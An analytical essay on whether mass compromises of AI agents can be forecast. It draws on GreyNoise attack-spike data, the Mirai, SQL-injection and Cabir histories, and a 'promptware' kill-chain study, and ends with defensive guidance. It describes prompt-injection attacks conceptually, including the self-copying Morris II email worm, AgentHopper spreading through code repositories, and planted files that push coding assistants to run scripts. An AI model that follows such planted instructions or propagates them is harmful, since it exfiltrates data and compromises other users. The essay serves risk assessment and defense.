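The best-measured precursor of this type comes from conventional software. GreyNoise (2025), a company that records hostile traffic with sensors across the internet, studied spikes in attacks on edge devices, which are the firewalls, VPN servers and similar equipment that connect a company's network to the internet. It found 216 spikes from September 2024 onward. In 80% of cases, someone disclosed a new flaw in the same technology within six weeks, and in 50% within three weeks.

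Most of the spikes were attempts to exploit old flaws. In CyberWire's *The CVE countdown clock* (2025), GreyNoise's Bob Rudis suggests that attackers use them to learn quietly who owns which device, since companies repaired the flaws long ago and ignore such attempts. The attackers would then have a fresh list of targets when a new flaw becomes available. This is a hypothesis, and GreyNoise claims only a correlation.

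The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Rudis puts the number of new flaws at under 30, so many of the 216 spikes must have preceded the same flaws. GreyNoise also left out products that attackers probe constantly, such as D-Link's, and found the pattern only in products from eight makers. Measuring how often a pattern holds in products chosen because they show it tends to inflate the hit rate. Even among those eight makers, Rudis would not rely on the signal for Citrix or MikroTik.

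A hit rate also needs a baseline. If a maker disclosed a flaw every four weeks on average, at random times, 78% of dates would be followed by a disclosure within six weeks, whether or not there had been a spike.

GreyNoise's second study, GreyNoise (2026), did compare its results with chance. It covered 18 makers over 103 days, and the median time from a surge to a disclosure was 11 days. According to SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures*, about half of 104 surges came within three weeks before a disclosure, 36% more than chance would produce. Chance would therefore account for about 38 of those roughly 52 surges, leaving about 14 that may have been real warnings.

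Cybersecurity Dive reports that a disclosure followed nearly two thirds of the surges within six weeks, down from 80% in the first study. The newer figure may be slightly too low, because GreyNoise published its results less than six weeks after the last surges. But the wider selection of makers probably explains part of the fall.

Individual cases can still be striking. GreyNoise's *Ten Days Before Zero* counts eight surges before the disclosure of a Cisco flaw with the maximum severity score, the earliest 39 days ahead. The same page describes the overall pattern as "confirmed by rigorous statistical testing". The numbers better support the report's more modest advice, quoted by SC Media, to treat the findings as "hypotheses worth investigating, not as validated detection logic".

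GreyNoise's method might work for the parts of agent systems that are open to the internet, such as the MCP servers that Pillar Security imitated with its decoys, because attackers have to search for them and the search is visible. Mail assistants and most coding agents have no public address to scan. An attacker can rehearse on a private copy, so the first thing an outsider sees may be the attack itself. GreyNoise could also check its spikes against a steady supply of dated CVE numbers, but weaknesses in agents often don't have one. And GreyNoise was predicting the disclosure of flaws, many of which never lead to a mass attack.

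### Rare attacks and false alarms

New flaws in edge devices are common, which makes them fairly easy to predict. A signal of the same quality would do much worse at predicting a rare event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mass compromise of agents begins in one week out of 200, or about once every four years. A certain warning sign appears in the week before 80% of these attacks, but it also appears in 10% of the weeks that no attack follows. Over 2,000 weeks, the average result would be:

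| | Warning sign | No warning sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack follows | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No attack follows | 199 | 1,791 | 1,990 |
| Total | 207 | 1,793 | 2,000 |

Only 8 of the 207 warnings, or 3.9%, would be correct. A company that switched off its agents at every warning would do so about once every ten weeks, nearly always when no attack was coming. The sign would still have some value, because it raises the estimated chance of an attack about eightfold, from 0.5% to 3.9%. That could justify a small step, such as a closer look at the logs.

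Reducing the false alarms would help far more than catching the two missed attacks. If the sign appeared before all ten attacks, 4.8% of warnings would be right. If it still appeared before only eight, but in just 1% of the quiet weeks, 29% would be right. Defenders should therefore prefer narrow signs, such as the same hidden instruction in mail to ten companies, to broad ones, such as more talk on forums.

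Nobody can measure any of these rates for agents, because no mass compromise of agents in the full sense has been confirmed. The next best evidence comes from earlier technologies, where some small trials grew into large attacks and others didn't.

### Mirai, SQL injection and Cabir

Mirai was a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under an attacker's control. In 2016 it took over home routers, cameras and video recorders and used them to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, describes botnets that came before it. Carna, which an anonymous researcher built in 2012 to measure the internet, reached about 420,000 devices by trying default passwords. BASHLITE, a family of malware for flooding attacks, used a short list of common usernames and passwords. Mirai's makers extended the list to 62 pairs, many specific to consumer devices,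 and added a much faster scanner.

Each device infected with Mirai searched for others to infect, so the botnet could grow without further work from its operator. An initial scan from a single address began at 01:42 UTC on 1 August, and the botnet emerged about three hours later. Within 20 hours it had infected 64,500 devices. Scanning provided only about three hours' warning of the outbreak, but the outbreak provided weeks of warning before the attacks that made Mirai famous, which began in mid-September.

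At the end of September, someone published Mirai's source code. Competing versions appeared, and Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 separate groups of control servers. One version exploited a flaw in home routers, which helped raise the number of infected devices to a peak of 600,000 in late November. By the end of February 2017, about 100,000 were still infected. The number probably fell because Deutsche Telekom repaired its customers' routers and other network operators took action.

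Four years before Mirai, the Carna botnet showed that one person could use default passwords to take control of hundreds of thousands of devices. Mirai's makers improved the method, but the bigger change was that they had a harmful use for the devices. A demonstration can therefore show that an attack is possible without helping much to predict when it will happen.

SQL injection took even longer to reach a mass scale. The security researcher Jeff Forristal described it in the hacker magazine Phrack in December 1998, and for years the best-known cases were attacks on individual sites. By 2008, automated campaigns were altering hundreds of thousands of web pages. The attackers used search engines to find sites that were likely to be vulnerable and sent each one the same database command, which added a link to malware wherever the database stored text. They didn't need to know how a site's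 database was organised. They also didn't need it to hold anything valuable, because they were targeting the site's visitors.

An equivalent attack on agents would need a goal that is equally profitable against every target. Stealing AI access keys might qualify, because thieves can now sell them easily. But SQL injection is an imperfect guide. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model may respond to a command less predictably than a database does, which makes a mass attack on agents harder to automate.

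The third case is a phone virus epidemic that researchers expected but that largely never came. Cabir, a worm that appeared in 2004, spread over Bluetooth between phones running the Symbian operating system, but only if the recipient accepted it. By 2009 there were more than 420 known smartphone viruses, but there had been no major outbreak. *Understanding the spreading patterns of mobile phone viruses* (Wang, González and colleagues, 2009) offered an explanation based on a simulation that used a phone company's anonymised records.

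In the simulation, a virus that sent itself by multimedia message could reach distant phones within hours, but it could infect only phones with the right operating system. When fewer than about 9.5% of all phones had that system, their owners formed small groups with no contacts between them, and the virus could not spread beyond the group where it started. At the time, the most popular smartphone system ran on only about 3% of phones. Wang and colleagues concluded that this low share had prevented a major outbreak, and that viruses would become a serious threat once a system passed the threshold. Their co-author Albert-László Barabási warned in Northeastern University's *Once smartphones become truly common, so will the viruses that attack them* that users could then become susceptible within minutes.

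Android and the iPhone's operating system passed a 9.5% market share long ago, making each a large enough shared target for an epidemic to be possible. Phones have had plenty of malware since, but no epidemic of the predicted kind. Low market share may well have protected phones in 2009, but the simulation assumed that a virus would infect every suitable phone it reached. That is much less likely on later phones, which limit what one app can do to the rest of the phone. Most people also install apps from stores that check them, and phone makers can send a fix to millions of phones.

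Mirai and the SQL injection campaigns reached their victims without anyone's consent. Attackers could quickly see which attempts had worked, and almost any victim was useful to them. Cabir needed a nearby phone and a cooperative owner, and it offered its makers no obvious way to make money. Attacks on agents fall in between. Anyone can email an assistant, and stolen keys are worth money, but the sender often can't tell whether the assistant ignored the instruction or never read it.

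### The case for "promptware"

Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has already become something closer to malware, and they call it promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages. The attacker gets an instruction into the model's input, overcomes the model's safeguards, and has the agent find out what it can reach. The instruction then stays in the agent's memory or stored documents, retrieves new commands, spreads to other systems and achieves the attacker's aim. Many attacks skip some of these stages.

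Of the 36 studies and incidents examined, which date from February 2023 to January 2026, none of the three from 2023 went beyond three stages. Of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026, 15 covered at least four stages, and six of those covered five, the maximum. The ability to spread also became more common, rising from none of the three cases in 2023 to three of 12 in 2024 and eight of the later 21.

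The Morris II worm, which researchers demonstrated in March 2024, shows how text could spread by itself. An email containing an instruction arrives and stays in the user's mail archive. When the user's email assistant later retrieves that message to help write a new email, the instruction makes the assistant copy the same text into it. The next recipient's assistant can then do the same. Another demonstration, AgentHopper, applied the idea to coding agents and spread through software repositories.

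The trend in these figures is real, but it mainly reflects what researchers have tried. Nearly all of the 36 cases are demonstrations, and Brodt and colleagues chose prominent ones, so the increase doesn't show that criminals are running longer attacks. The paper presents the $47,000 taken from an AI agent called Freysa in November 2024 as the first real financial loss, but this happened in a public contest to persuade the agent to hand over its money.

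The comparison with malware is also debatable. A conventional worm runs the same code on every vulnerable machine, while a model may ignore, shorten or reword the text it is supposed to copy. The prompt itself gave the attacker continuing control in only two of the 36 cases. Several other attacks used a prompt to get ordinary malware onto the machine. The malware then carried out the rest of the attack, and security teams already know how to look for it.

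A self-spreading message dies out unless each compromised assistant compromises, on average, more than one other. As a rough calculation, suppose an assistant sends the message to 200 contacts, and 5% of them have an assistant that could pass it on. That makes ten assistants, so the message keeps spreading only if more than 10% of them follow it. Each compromised assistant would compromise an average of 0.06 others at the 0.6% rate for closed models in the summarising trial, and 8.5 at the 85% rate Tenet reported for coding agents.

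The required rate falls as assistants become more common. If half of the contacts had a suitable assistant, a rate of 1% would be enough. The share of people with the same product matters, as it did in the phone study, but so does the chance that each contact leads to an infection, which the phone study took for granted. A message that copies itself also has to appear in both what an assistant reads and what it writes, so a provider could look for that repetition and block the message for all its users at once.

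Defenders have concentrated on stopping an attack's first instruction. Brodt and colleagues found far fewer defenses against an attack spreading, and none against it making an agent explore its surroundings. Those later defenses matter because an attack that gets in does little harm if it can't spread or reach anything valuable.

### Three ways it could happen

**Criminal kits for common assistants.** A seller might find an instruction that works reliably on one popular mail assistant and package it for people with little skill, as the publication of Mirai's code let others run their own botnets. The tools that Proofpoint found are the main evidence for this. The reuse of templates on web pages and the 32% rise in malicious texts that Google reported are weak evidence, because neither shows that an attack worked. Sellers still need an instruction that works on enough assistants to outperform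 ordinary phishing. They can test instructions privately, so they could find one without anyone else noticing.

**A poisoned component could spread through coding agents.** Past package compromises show that criminals can already reach thousands of developers through a single release, and Dustmaker's operators have planted files that push coding assistants to run their scripts. In the known cases, however, ordinary code spread the malware. No agent read a malicious instruction in one project and copied it into another for the next agent to copy in turn. AgentHopper showed that this can be done, but criminals may never need it, because stolen publishing keys already let them spread malware quickly. A large supply-chain attack on users of coding agents is therefore quite likely, but one that depends on agents following malicious instructions is less likely.

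Thousands of businesses may run their agents on the same company's servers, so one flaw in that shared platform could expose many of them. Zenity's demonstration showed that broad permissions can let an attacker use one manipulated agent to reach others in the same customer account. To compromise many businesses, the attacker would still have to cross from one customer's account into another's, which Zenity didn't show. This may be the hardest step, because cloud companies have long experience of keeping customers apart. This kind of attack would also give the least warning, since the attacker needs neither a criminal market nor infected packages, and only the platform's operator may be able to see the preparations.

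The observations below would help show whether each of these is happening. Those in the last column count as evidence only if someone has looked where an attack would leave traces.

| Possible course | What would show that the missing step had been taken | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kits for common assistants | The same hidden instruction in mail to unrelated companies, with logs of assistants sending out data in response | The tools stay on sale for a year, but mail providers searching for their output find almost none, or find that assistants ignore it |
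| Component spreading through coding agents | Copies of one instruction in unrelated projects, with session records showing that agents read it and wrote it there | Agents open many poisoned projects without copying the instruction, or all the spreading comes from install scripts and stolen keys |
| Flaw in a shared platform | Agents of unrelated customers take similar unauthorised actions, and the operator traces them to one breach | Repeated independent tests fail to cross between customers, and real incidents stay within one account |

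Early, private warnings would be most useful for the kits, because several mail providers could each see a small part of the same campaign. For coding agents, much of the evidence would be in public repositories, where researchers can search for it themselves. But hidden text is now common in harmless project notes, so researchers would have to look for copying between unrelated projects, not just count suspicious texts.

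### Precautions that don't depend on a forecast

Companies can limit the damage from all of these attacks without knowing which will come first. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The US National Security Agency, a co-publisher, announced the guidance on 30 April 2026 (NSA, 2026). The guidance acknowledges that threat intelligence about agents is still evolving, and recommends using them only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. It also suggests asking whether a repetitive task is necessary and, if so, whether it needs an agent.

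One of its invented examples shows why permissions matter. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. The damage would be much the same whether the attacker began with a hidden instruction, a poisoned component or a flaw in the platform.

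The guidance contains more than a hundred recommendations and doesn't rank them, so a small company will have to choose. Narrow permissions should come first, since they reduce the loss however the attacker gets in. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises giving each agent its own identity and only the access its current task requires, with credentials that expire when the task is done and are useless to anyone who steals them later. Companies should also separate high-risk agents from other systems and allow only approved tools, in versions that someone has checked. A list of approved versions would have kept many users away from the malicious releases of LiteLLM and Nx, although it can't help if the approved version is malicious.

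The guidance calls for human approval of actions that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse, such as deleting records or sending data out of the network. It adds that the people who design or run the system must decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this decision itself could be persuaded not to ask for approval.

Good records would help companies detect attacks and recover from them. The guidance recommends logging which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and keeping the logs where the agent can't alter them. These logs would provide the evidence that most suspected cases lack. Companies should also be able to restore an agent to an earlier, trusted version, including a clean copy of its memory in case an attacker has planted instructions there.

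These measures make agents slower and less useful, which the guidance explicitly accepts by putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Many companies will not go that far. A less disruptive option is to prepare stricter settings in advance and switch them on when a specific warning sign appears. For example, if a company's mail provider finds the same hidden instruction at several other firms, the company could require approval for every email its assistant sends for the next week. If the alarm proves false, the company loses a little convenience and can restore the old settings.
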